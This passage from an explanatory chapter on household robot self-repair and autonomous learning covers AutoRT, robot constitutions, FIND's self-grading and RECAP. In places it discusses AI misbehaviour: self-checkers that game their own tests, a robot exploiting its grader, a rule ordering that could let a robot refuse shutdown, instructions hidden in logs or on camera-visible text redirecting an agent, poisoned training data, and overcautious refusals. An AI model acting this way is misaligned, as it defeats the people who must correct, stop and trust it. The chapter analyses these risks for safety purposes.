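Restoring an earlier policy could also make matters worse. If the newer version had learned to support cups from underneath because the pad was worn, the robot would go back to gripping them by the sides.

### Working on a machine that stays switched on

Before a technician reaches into an industrial robot, they cut the power and lock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. A robot that repairs itself can't cut all its power, because it needs electricity for its computer, its cameras and at least one arm. Even while its main battery is out for a swap, the arms need power from another source.

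Designers could reduce the danger by letting the robot cut power to the damaged arm alone, with brakes to keep that arm from falling. The other arm would still be moving a metal tool, perhaps close to a battery or a live cable. It would also have to press against the robot's own body, which collision-avoidance software normally prevents, so the software would need an exception. If a toddler put a hand into the open joint, the robot might mistake the resistance for a stiff screw. It would be safer to allow such repairs only in a closed room or an enclosed service station, and to stop them whenever somebody comes near.

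A poor repair can also pass the robot's own test. A crooked screw may resist turning just like a tight one, and an arm held together by that screw may lift an empty cup but fail under a full saucepan. In *MOTIO*, the robot tests more directly whether the job achieved its purpose. After tightening the vise, it lets go and withdraws the support to see whether the vise still holds the workpiece.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot makes 1,000 repairs, of which 800 are sound, and its test passes 99% of the sound ones and 30% of the poor ones. Then 792 sound repairs and 60 poor ones pass, so about 7% of accepted repairs are poor. If the robot repeated the test, the same 60 would probably pass again. A second test with the same error rates, but whose errors were unrelated to the first's, would pass only 18 of them, or about 2% of accepted repairs. Brooks and Roy ask whether the original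 monitoring system or an independent one should verify a repair, and this example supports using an independent one.

Independent checks matter even more when the robot can rewrite its own tests. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Improves the Robot?* that a checker that judges changes to itself could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. They recommend an outside evaluator that the robot can't read, train on or modify. The manufacturer of a household robot could run such an evaluation remotely after a software repair, but a mechanical repair would need a measurement in the home, for instance with a force gauge built into the charging station.

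Some repairs change a part that protects people. A replacement gripper pad may be stiffer than the original and hurt more when it pinches a finger. A new brake may take longer to stop the arm. Even the PR2's hooks would affect safety in a home, because a robot carrying extra bags is heavier and harder to stop, and a hook can catch on clothing. Brooks and Roy add that a repair may speed up wear on other parts, so testing only the repaired part can miss this damage.

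Designers can limit self-repair more strictly in software. ASPIRE's agents can combine the functions they receive but can't add new ones, which limits the tasks they can solve and, according to Lu and colleagues, helps keep debugging safe. A household robot could enforce its speed and force limits in lower-level code that the agent can't edit. If the agent's best fix for a slipping cup exceeded the force limit, the program would fail its test, and the robot would have to ask for a new pad.

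Hardware has no equivalent of write permission, since an arm that can reach a screw can usually loosen it. The maker could keep brakes, force sensors and the emergency stop behind covers that the robot can't open, and have a technician service them after switching the power off. In the EU, changing such parts after sale can create legal duties.

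## Robots that choose their own tasks: AutoRT in four office buildings

Repairing a robot only restores the abilities it had before the fault. To improve, it needs new experience, which teleoperation supplies slowly because each robot needs a person to operate it. Robots can also collect data autonomously, but Gao and colleagues point out that they have to seek out situations their past data don't cover, not just repeat their current policy. In a home, a robot would look around the kitchen for something it has never tried.

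Google's QT-Opt project of 2018 was an early example of autonomous data collection. Seven robot arms in a laboratory practised a single task, grasping objects, and made more than 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot-hours, according to Gao and colleagues. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Google DeepMind team ran 53 robots for seven months in four office buildings, with people walking about, and let language models choose the tasks.

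### How AutoRT picks a task

Each robot had one arm on a wheeled base and a camera on its head. It repeated the following steps:

1. The robot drives to a spot that probably has objects worth handling.
2. A VLM describes the scene and names five objects in it, such as soap, a napkin and a sponge.
3. A language model reads this description, together with a list of rules, and proposes tasks.
4. A language model checks the proposals against the rules. It either assigns each task to one of the available ways of moving the arm or rejects it with a reason.
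5. The software picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.
6. A program scores the recording for novelty, and the robot starts again.

For the first step, the robots share a map on which a VLM has turned each detected object into a list of numbers φ, so that similar things have similar lists. Ahn and colleagues averaged the lists for several dozen everyday names, such as apple, sponge and coffee machine, to get a reference φ_q. Each object i on the map then gets a score

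scoreᵢ = (φᵢ · φ_q − min) / (max − min)

where φᵢ · φ_q measures how similar the object is to the reference, and min and max are the lowest and highest similarities on the map. The chance of driving to an object is proportional to its score, so a robot chooses one that scores 0.8 four times as often as one that scores 0.2. The everyday names include "human". One word among dozens hardly shifts the average, but it is an odd choice for robots whose rules forbid tasks involving people.

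The novelty score compares the first and last images of an attempt with 1,000 clusters of earlier attempts. The further the attempt is from the nearest cluster, the higher its score. In a pilot study, the robots spoke their scores aloud and the supervisors rearranged the scene to raise them, which led to crooked tables, upturned recycling bins and objects on chairs. The score doesn't measure success or safety. It ignores everything between the first and last images, so a robot that bumped into somebody halfway through could score the same as one that didn't.

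### A constitution for office robots

Ahn and colleagues call their list of rules a robot constitution. It is plain English text in the language model's prompt. The first three rules adapt the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*. In Asimov's version, a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

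AutoRT's first rule is only "A robot may not injure a human being." Ahn and colleagues cut the clause about inaction because their robots had limited means of acting and they did not want to bias the robots towards doing nothing. They also ranked self-protection above obedience because the robots needed more protection from people's requests than people needed from the robots.

Taken literally, the new order of the rules could let a robot refuse to be switched off. This hardly mattered in AutoRT because the rules governed only the choice of tasks, and anyone could press a physical stop button. A household robot whose language model also handled spoken commands would need an explicit exception for commands to switch off.

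The other rules are more practical. One reads "This robot shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things", and others forbid sharp and electrical objects. Two more state that the robot has only one arm and must not lift anything heavier than a book. Operators can also add a final rule with a request, such as to collect gardening tasks.

Language models were good at proposing sensible tasks. In a test with 75 proposals per method, the robot could have carried out 77% of AutoRT's guided proposals, and 61% were relevant to the operators' request. For a simpler program that paired verbs with objects at random, the figures were 52% and 27%, partly because it proposed tasks like "open keyboard".

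The rules would not work well in a home because they would stop a robot from washing a knife, loading a dishwasher or helping someone out of a chair.

### 77,000 attempts, mostly with a script

The language models chose the tasks but did not move the arm. For each attempt, the software selected a scripted picking routine, a human teleoperator, or RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, to control it.

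| What moved the arm | Attempts | Share of attempts | Success rate | Successes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted routine | 73,293 | 95% | 21% | 15,400 |
| Person | 3,060 | 4% | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 1% | 4.7% | 44 |

Most of AutoRT's autonomy came from a short program that could only pick things up. It located the named object, lowered the gripper to it, closed the gripper, lifted it 25 cm and stopped. A language model wrote the first draft, and the researchers fixed cases it had missed.

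One routine in the published code could be dangerous around people. If the arm has not moved for ten time steps, the routine closes the gripper, on the assumption that the arm can get no closer to the object. This makes sense at the limit of the arm's reach, but the routine would also close the gripper if somebody's hand were in the way. It relies on a separate force limit to stop the arm.

RT-2 did badly because the rooms and objects differed so much from its training data, so Ahn and colleagues ran it less often. People made only 4% of the attempts but accounted for about 14% of the successes. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place. Staff also scattered toys, soda cans and other objects around the rooms and swapped them daily so the robots would find something new.

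It is unclear how much the robots learned from the data AutoRT collected. Ahn and colleagues retrained RT-1, an older policy, on a mixture of its original data and AutoRT's. The retrained policy succeeded at picking things up from different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0 of 24, and at wiping in 3 of 10, up from 1 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain either gain. Ahn and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and note that such varied data, with few examples of each task, are hard to learn from.

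### What the filter let through

To test the filter, the researchers took all 259 tasks that AutoRT proposed in 64 scenes and labelled each one as suitable or unsuitable.

| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

The filter caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, or 55%. This raised the share of suitable tasks from 88% to 93%, but the filter also rejected 28 suitable tasks. Those rejections matter little, because a language model can propose ten more tasks in seconds. The 14 unsuitable tasks that passed are a bigger problem, though some may have been impossible rather than dangerous. Ahn and colleagues counted both kinds as unsuitable, so Gao and colleagues overstate the danger when they describe all 31 as unsafe.

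All 14 came from prompts for teleoperation, and the operators refused to carry them out. Those prompts told the language model to avoid boring tasks and to propose "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions". For the scripted routine, the model only had to name an object after the word "pick", so it had far fewer ways to propose a bad task.

This result is reassuring about AutoRT, but much less so about a robot that works alone. As policies improve, robots will be able to attempt the varied tasks that AutoRT left to people, and these are the tasks on which its filter failed. If a household robot chose 20 such tasks a day and 14 in every 214 were unsuitable, it would attempt about nine unsuitable tasks a week. The rate for varied tasks was probably higher, because the 214 also included simple ones.

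### Scissors, toy animals and people

The researchers also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They compared three prompts for proposing tasks. One encouraged unsafe ideas with examples such as poking someone with a pen, one left out the constitution, and one included it. They then passed the proposals through a filter with or without the constitution. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were unsuitable.

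| Prompt for proposing tasks | No filter | Filter without constitution | Filter with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages unsafe tasks | 36 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 2 of 15 |
| No constitution | 41 of 50 | 29 of 34 | 6 of 14 |
| Constitution included | 15 of 50 | 13 of 39 | 5 of 30 |

Adding the written rules to the first prompt cut the share of unsuitable proposals from 82% to 30%, and adding them to the filter as well cut it to 17%. Without the rules, the filter was nearly useless, even though its prompt still contained a few worked examples that cited them.

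However, the two checks were not independent. The filter with the constitution caught 35 of the 41 unsuitable tasks (85%) that the model proposed without rules. At that rate, it would have missed about 2 of the 15 unsuitable tasks that the model proposed with rules, but it missed 5. This is probably because a model tends to miss the same dangers when it checks tasks as when it proposes them.

(The paper prints the number caught in this case as 26 of 39, which does not fit its other figures. With 15 unsuitable proposals and 5 left over, the filter must have caught 10 of 15. Both fractions come to 67%, so the printed percentage is right.)

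The filter also applied its rules inconsistently. In a scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher, it rejected picking up the extinguisher because it was too heavy, then allowed the robot to rotate it to check its label. Both checks depend on the same description of the scene, so if the VLM fails to mention a toddler behind the table, neither check can detect that a task would put the toddler at risk.

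### How much of the safety came from the rules

AutoRT had several safeguards that did not depend on a language model:

- The robots paused when the force on a joint exceeded a set limit.
- Anyone could stop a robot with a physical button.
- A person had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier surrounded its work area.
- Staff removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle.
- Operators checked each task before they demonstrated it.

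Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), which announced AutoRT, describes the operation as safe but states that prompting language models correctly "cannot guarantee safety". Ahn and colleagues don't report how often the force limit was triggered or a supervisor pressed the button, so readers can't calculate how much each safeguard contributed to safety.

Still, most of the protection against injury probably came from the people and the physical limits. About 95% of attempts used a routine that could only pick things up, in rooms from which staff had removed dangerous objects, so the constitution was rarely needed to keep a robot from handling something like a knife. Its filter made 14 mistakes in the sample of 259 tasks, and people caught all of them. The rules were more useful for saving labour, because without them supervisors would have had to reject many more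 bad tasks.

Rules about tasks also can't make a robot's movements safe. "Pick up the cup" is an acceptable task, but a robot can still swing its elbow into someone's face while doing it. Preventing this requires a safety filter that checks the robot's movements.

The physical safeguards are harder to reproduce in a home than the text.

| Safeguard | In an office with staff | In a home at night |
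|---|---|---|
| Written constitution | Reduces bad proposals | Works equally well, but needs different rules |
| Force limit | Stops the arm after contact | Still works, but may be too late for a small child |
| Stop button | Supervisor is close by | Nobody may be awake to press it |
| Person in line of sight | One for every three to five robots | Absent |
| Removal of unsafe objects | Staff do it | Knives, kettles and medicines stay |

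The safeguards that need an attentive person would disappear first, because the main reason to let a robot practise at night is that nobody has to watch it.

### Longer constitutions

A home contains far more hazards than a dozen handwritten rules can cover. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) therefore had AI models write the rules. They start with an ordinary photograph from a robot's or person's camera. A VLM suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change. The VLM then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Another program merges thousands of these rules into a constitution.

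A language model refines a rule by inventing a situation in which following it would be wrong, then adding an amendment. For example, a robot that must never injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model's judgement of an instruction matches people's. Some of its questions come from photographs like these, and others from reports of injuries treated in US hospitals. Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, the model applied the rules. In adversary mode, which imitates a model that someone has tampered with, a prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly.

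| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length (characters) | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about being a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's top alignment rate, 84.3%, is the average of the last row. This constitution is about as long as a short novel, so it is slow for a robot to process and hard for a person to review. For a model that already behaves well, it raises the alignment rate by only about four percentage points over having no rules, and two lines about being a good person do slightly better. Detailed rules help mainly when the model's judgement is bad, because a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" has the same meaning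 whether or not the model is corrupted.

Amending a constitution more times doesn't always improve it. In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests constitutions on dilemmas from science fiction, ten rounds of amendments to Asimov's laws lowered their average score from 75.3% to 63.3%.

Strict rules can also stop a robot from doing harmless tasks. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting rules takes common sense. They also propose running the constitution on a separate, protected computer that checks every command before it reaches the motors, though they did not build one.

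To follow its rule against lifting anything heavier than a book, AutoRT must also judge an object's weight by sight. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave leading models a limit, such as a maximum weight, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limit in 39% to 75% of cases. The best models of the time identified the most likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios, but GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on videos.

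Newer models have improved but still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao et al., 2026) tested whether models understood a physical hazard and responded safely. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the whole decision right in 56% of tasks based on a single moment and 62% of those that unfolded over time. Such benchmarks concentrate on dangerous situations, so the error rate in an ordinary kitchen should be much lower.

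### General models in charge of robots

AutoRT's language models could choose between a picking script, an unreliable VLA and a human operator. Today's general-purpose models have much better tools. In *HomeBody*, a project at Stanford and Caltech, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. GPT Astra directly calls a library of skills for walking, picking up and placing objects, and opening drawers, without a VLA in between.

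GPT Astra first directs the robot around the room, then uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the kitchen. This lets the model account for things that are out of view when it plans. In one demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. The robot found it in a drawer, handed it over and threw away a spoiled carton. When a skill fails, the model receives the result and can change its plan.

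Handing someone medicine would have broken AutoRT's rule against tasks involving humans, yet it is a good example of why people want such robots. The robot might bring the wrong medicine, and neither a force limit nor a stop button would prevent that. HomeBody's two successful demonstrations show that the approach can work in a real kitchen, but they are too few to establish how often it fails.

General models still depend heavily on pretrained skills. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with a simulated arm. When the models directed the arm's movements themselves, the best completed 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a VLA, but the two together still performed slightly worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA could not do by itself.

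A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it controls a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews simulated tests of seven frontier models. The models refused 73% of harmful instructions when they answered in text, but only 25% when they wrote code for the robot and 18–19% when they issued movement commands directly. AutoRT's constitution checked tasks written as short English sentences, the format in which models refuse most reliably. Such a check would be much less useful in a system that turns requests directly into code or movement.

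Google DeepMind now tests for some of these problems. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether a model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the model that directs the robot, can also stop a humanoid when someone comes near and resume once the area is clear. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which would seem to include a robot carrying hot soup past a toddler.

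### Practising without a supervisor

Some robots already collect data without anyone present. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a VLM proposed tasks for a robot arm and a VLA attempted them for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. Software kept the joints within conservative limits and the arm within a fixed workspace. When an object drifted towards the edge, the VLM prompted the VLA to bring it back.

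Yin and colleagues wanted to record slips, collisions and missed grasps, which human demonstrators mostly avoid. They used the recordings to train a model that predicts what the camera will see after each movement. Practising inside this model improved the robot's success rate on real tasks by up to 65%. To get more varied behaviour, they worded instructions in ways that made the VLA less predictable. Making a robot less predictable is reasonable for an arm confined to a small workspace, but not for a robot that can walk into a child's bedroom.

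Seeking out useful experience can make a robot less safe. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes newer systems that can direct data collection towards weaknesses revealed by earlier attempts. The robot learns more from each attempt, but it spends its time on the tasks it does worst. A household robot that practises this way should start with towels and plastic cups, even if its records show that it has most to learn about handling glasses.

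People also remain involved in robot learning that is described as autonomous. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots improve a shared policy from their own attempts, but operators still reset the scenes and label each attempt as a success or failure, which a robot practising alone would have to do itself. Research reviewed by Gao and colleagues found that resets and success detection remain major burdens, and that for some tasks a few human demonstrations are more useful than many autonomous attempts.

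## Robots that grade their own practice: the FIND experiment

A robot that practises alone needs a way to prepare the scene for each attempt and judge whether the attempt succeeded. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used software for most of this work. Their system, FIND, uses a VLM instead of a person as the success evaluator, which judges each attempt. The VLM's grades determine what the robot learns, so a grading error can teach the robot the wrong behaviour.

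### Practising whatever the table allows

Fang and colleagues placed two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree (a stand with pegs) within reach of a robot arm. They wrote four pairs of tasks in which each task undoes the other. The robot could put a cube into the bowl or take it out, stack the cubes or unstack them, open the drawer or close it, and hang up the mug or take it down. The arm ran the π0.5 model, which they had trained on 50 demonstrations of each task.

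Practice then runs in a loop:

1. A VLM looks at the table and works out which of the eight tasks are possible. The robot can't close a drawer that is already shut, for example.
2. The software picks one of the possible tasks at random, favouring those at which the robot has recently done badly.
3. A camera photographs the table, the robot attempts the task, and the camera takes a second photograph.
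4. The VLM compares the two photographs and grades the attempt as a success or a failure.
5. The grade goes into the task's record and into training. The robot starts again from whatever is now on the table.

In FIND, the robot starts from the current scene, so most resets are unnecessary. Fang and colleagues argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn, because tidying up after a failure can be harder than the original task. FIND's fixed list of tasks makes it more predictable than AutoRT, which used a language model to generate tasks.

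Each possible task gets a weight

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the share of successes in the last 20 attempts at that task. The small constant ε keeps mastered tasks in rotation, so the software can detect if the robot gets worse at them. The chance of picking a task is its weight divided by the total weight of all the tasks that are possible at that moment. The table applies this rule to four household tasks, with invented success rates.

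| Task | Recent success | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 95% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Stack plastic cups | 80% | 0.20 | 13% |
| Stack plates | 50% | 0.50 | 32% |
| Put away wine glasses | 20% | 0.80 | 52% |

When Fang and colleagues removed the rule, the robot improved markedly more slowly. But the rule also concentrates practice on the tasks the robot is most likely to fail. If the robot in the table practised all four tasks equally, it would fail 39% of the time. With these weights it would fail 60% of the time, and more than half its practice would involve wine glasses. The extra failures hardly matter when the robot is practising with cubes and a drawer. In a home, designers could also reduce a task's weight according to how much damage a failure might do.

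### A small correction to a frozen policy

The π0.5 policy doesn't change during practice. Instead, a much smaller network learns to adjust its movements:

a(corrected) = a(base) + α × Δa

Here a(base) is the movement that π0.5 proposes, Δa is the adjustment, and α limits its size. The adjustment starts at zero, so the robot at first moves exactly as π0.5 proposes.

Another network, the critic, learns from the VLM's grades to estimate the value Q of a movement, which is roughly the chance that the attempt will end in success. The robot uses the corrected movement only if

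Q(corrected) − Q(base) > δ

and otherwise makes the movement that π0.5 proposed. If δ were 0.05, for instance, the robot would accept a correction that raised the estimate from 0.55 to 0.62, but not one that raised it to 0.58. Removing this rule also made the robot improve less.

This design has some safety advantages, because the corrections are small and an engineer can switch them off to restore the original policy. But the critic estimates only success, so a correction that made the robot grip a mug hard enough to crack it would pass as long as the mug ended up on its peg.

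### Six hours at the table

Fang and colleagues trained the robot in five separate runs. At the end of each run, people judged 20 attempts at every task, none of which were used for training. The average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. The final average covers 800 attempts, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, about one every 47 seconds. A person had to intervene 30 times, 21 of them because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, 7 because it had left objects in an arrangement that was hard to separate, and 2 because an object had ended up out of reach. Most of these situations rarely appeared in π0.5's training data, so the robot had learned little about how to recover from them.

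The longest stretch without a rescue was 48 minutes, which is impressive for a robot that also chooses and grades its own tasks, but far too short for it to practice alone overnight. At the experiment's overall rate, eight hours of practice would require 40 rescues. With everyone asleep, the robot would probably get stuck within the first hour and have to wait until morning.

The tasks were also unusually easy to undo. A robot can't restore a cracked egg to practise on it again, and spilled milk doesn't leave the table ready for another useful task. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not extend to tasks that are hard to undo.

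### How accurate are the grades?

To choose a grader, Fang and colleagues tested five models on 100 pairs of before-and-after photographs that people had labelled. The models were right 95% to 100% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra made no mistakes, so they chose it. Even a perfect score on 100 pairs leaves some doubt, because a model with a 3% error rate would get all 100 right about one time in twenty. That error rate would mean about 14 wrong grades in the six-hour run.

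These scores are much higher than the 77% balanced accuracy of the best model that Navasardyan and colleagues tested on recordings from many different robots. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the tasks probably matter more. They found that models were highly reliable when success could be judged from which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on physical contact. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that involved a lot of contact.

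Most of FIND's tasks are easy to grade, since a cube is plainly in the bowl or outside it. Many household tasks are harder to grade, such as pushing a plug fully into its socket or sealing the lid on a box of soup. Models also tended to label attempts "success" when the evidence was unclear, and more reasoning did not correct this.

Grading models make some mistakes that would be obvious to a person. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a model that gave full marks to a robot for putting a toy monkey on a towel, although the robot was still holding the monkey in the air. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked. *Robometer* (2026) reports that in cluttered scenes, RoboReward's own grading model often gave full marks to a robot that was handling the wrong object.

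### What the robot learns from a wrong grade

A grader that is right 95% of the time can still produce very poor data if the robot usually fails. The table shows 2,000 attempts in which the grader misjudges 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures.

| Robot's success rate | Successes graded correctly | Failures graded as successes | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
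| 55% | 1,045 | 45 | 4% |
| 20% | 380 | 80 | 17% |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

At FIND's starting success rate of 55%, about 4% of the recorded successes would be false, compared with half for a task that the robot almost never completes. FIND gives more weight to such tasks, so the robot collects most of its experience on tasks where its recorded successes are least reliable.

How much this matters depends on the training method. If engineers trained a policy to imitate the recorded successes, half its examples of the hardest task would show the robot failing. FIND's critic learns from failures as well, which makes it less sensitive to random errors. With 5% errors in each direction, a movement that leads to success with probability p earns an average grade of

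0.05 + 0.9p

Better movements still earn higher grades, so the robot learns more slowly but in the right direction.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. For example, the VLM might mistake a mug leaning against its peg for one hanging on it. Leaning the mug is easy and would always count as a success, while hanging it works only half the time. The critic would learn to score leaning higher, and the robot would use corrections that lead to it. The task's recorded success rate would then climb towards 100%, its weight would fall to the minimum, and the robot would almost stop practising a task it had never learned.

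Inaccurate grades can hold back a real robot's learning. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot practised putting a lid on a pot while a VLM graded its attempts. With an ordinary prompt, the VLM often accepted failures, and the robot learned a much weaker policy. After the researchers used demonstrations to improve the prompt, the robot did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test of success.

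Designers can also make the grader stricter. *VLAW* (2026) accepts an attempt only if the VLM gives the answer "yes" a probability above 80%, which substantially reduced false successes. A stricter grader also rejects more real successes, but this is often worthwhile. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), false successes did much more damage than false failures, and a 10% error rate did no damage. However, that study used the grades to decide when a robot should move on to its next command, not to train it. The errors were also random, whereas a real grader may repeat the same mistake many times in a row.

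FIND's robot doesn't seem to have learned to exploit its grader. At the end of training, the robot's success rate was 70.4% by the VLM's grading and 71.9% by people's. A household robot's grades would also need to be compared with people's from time to time, because a rising score could mean either that the robot has improved or that it has found a weakness in the grading.

### What two photographs miss

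Like AutoRT's novelty score, FIND's grades don't reflect anything that happens between the two photographs. An attempt can therefore count as a success even if the arm hits somebody's hand on the way to the mug tree, or if the robot drops the mug, picks it up and hangs it with a crack facing away from the camera. In either case, training makes the robot more likely to repeat those movements.

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) review about 150 methods for judging robots and point out that a single label of success or failure is often too crude, because attempts also differ in safety and quality. They find that judgements that take fewer resources, come earlier or are made more often are generally weaker evidence of whether the robot did the task well. For example, asking a VLM a question about two photographs takes few resources, but a person who is there to watch the whole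 attempt can notice far more.

A robot could record harm separately, using video and force sensors, and exclude any attempt in which it hit something. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) did something similar by hand in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*. They ran the π0.5 model on a two-armed robot that differed slightly from the robots in the model's training data. The robot usually reached for the right object but could not grasp it. Before training on these attempts, they discarded those with unsafe contact, such as a gripper wedged against the rim of a laundry basket.

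Most of the remaining attempts had failed, but they were still useful for training. When Garg and colleagues combined them with a few human demonstrations of picking things up, success at picking up cubes rose from 65% with the demonstrations alone to 90%. Success at placing objects, which nobody had demonstrated on this robot, rose from 0% to 55%. So an attempt's value as training data doesn't depend only on whether it completed the task. An attempt that succeeded by shoving a person's arm aside can be bad training data.

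### Contaminated training data

Bad data can also get into training without a wrong grade. If somebody bumps the camera, a week of recordings may pair the right movements with the wrong view. Zhou and colleagues warn that records can also leave out human help, which makes an assisted success look like the robot's own. If the log of FIND's six-hour run left out the 30 rescues, the robot would appear to have worked unaided.

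People can also contaminate data on purpose. Someone with access to the recordings or the grades could label harmful behaviour as successful. If the change affected only a rare situation, ordinary tests would probably miss it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that if an AI agent reads logs or edits code, instructions hidden in that material could redirect it. They conclude that outside content must never be able to change the safety rules or disable the means of stopping the robot. For a household robot with a VLM, outside content includes any text its camera can see, such as the words on a cereal packet or a television screen.

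The danger grows when many robots share a policy, since bad data from one home can affect the robots in all the others. Manufacturers can limit the damage by recording where each attempt came from, who or what graded it, and which version of the policy was running. If they later discover a faulty grader or a tampered log, they can remove the affected attempts and retrain the policy, since deleting the recordings alone doesn't undo what it learned from them.

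### People as graders: RECAP

RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding and espresso-making robots, leaves the grading to people. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, explain, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the software turns the label into a reward for every time step:

- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −C for the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
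- −1 for every other step

If the robot is 50 steps from finishing a shirt, its remaining rewards add up to about −50, while an attempt heading for failure has a much lower total. The value function learns to predict these totals, so it can identify a single mistake within a long attempt. In one attempt, the robot's left arm swung up and crumpled the shirt. The value function marked this as a setback, even though the robot recovered and finished folding.

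RECAP scores every action, including those in failed attempts. It converts each score into the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and adds that text to the policy's input during training. During deployment, the policy always receives the positive label, which prompts it to act in the way it has learned to associate with good results. The version of RECAP in *Learning from Fleet Experience* also trains on both successful and failed attempts.

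Keeping the poor actions seems to help. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with an older method that gives poor actions little or no weight, and the robot trained with the older method was much slower. In a later version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy on demonstrations and human corrections without the robot's unaided attempts. That policy folded fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour than one trained on all three.

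In one test, the robot improved without human corrections or new demonstrations. Amin and colleagues started with a shirt laid out in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

| | FIND | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | VLM compares two photographs | People judge several aspects of each attempt |
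| Resets | Robot starts from the current scene, and people rescue it when it gets stuck | People |
| What the training changes | A small correction network | The VLA itself |
| When training happens | During practice | Between rounds of practice |

Human graders can catch some of what photographs miss. An espresso attempt failed if the robot spilled coffee or dropped the portafilter (the handled metal basket that holds the grounds), and graders checked assembled boxes for damage. But people make mistakes too. When an expert takes over to correct the robot, RECAP labels all of the expert's actions as positive, including any clumsy ones, so some labels can be wrong. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act perfectly.

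Each round of RECAP starts from the original pretrained model instead of the previous round's policy, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. This should also make mistakes easier to undo. A wrong label stays in the data until someone removes it, but the next round then starts from a model that never learned from it.

### Six levels of self-improvement

FIND's robot gets better at its tasks, but people designed its rule for choosing tasks, its grading method and its training procedure, and these stay fixed. In their October 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues use this distinction to define six levels of self-improvement.

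| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where it improves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people labelling or intervening | Not applicable |
| L1 | How it performs tasks | The same task |
| L2 | How it performs tasks and how it improves | The same task |
| L3 | How it performs tasks | Across tasks |
| L4 | How it performs tasks and how it improves | Across tasks |
| L5 | As L4, with independent evidence that each new way of improving works better than the last | Across tasks |

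Two tasks count as different only if they require different sequences of skills. Picking up a cup from a table is the same task as picking one up from the top of a cabinet, but taking one out of a closed cabinet is different because the robot has to open the door.

RECAP belongs at L0 because people label the attempts. FIND's robot grades its own attempts, but the tests covered only tasks it had practised, so FIND reaches L1 at most. If the 30 rescues count as intervention in the learning, FIND belongs at L0 too. The levels measure independence rather than skill or safety. RECAP's robot made espresso for 13 hours despite being at L0, and the people who label its attempts can also notice when it learns something dangerous.

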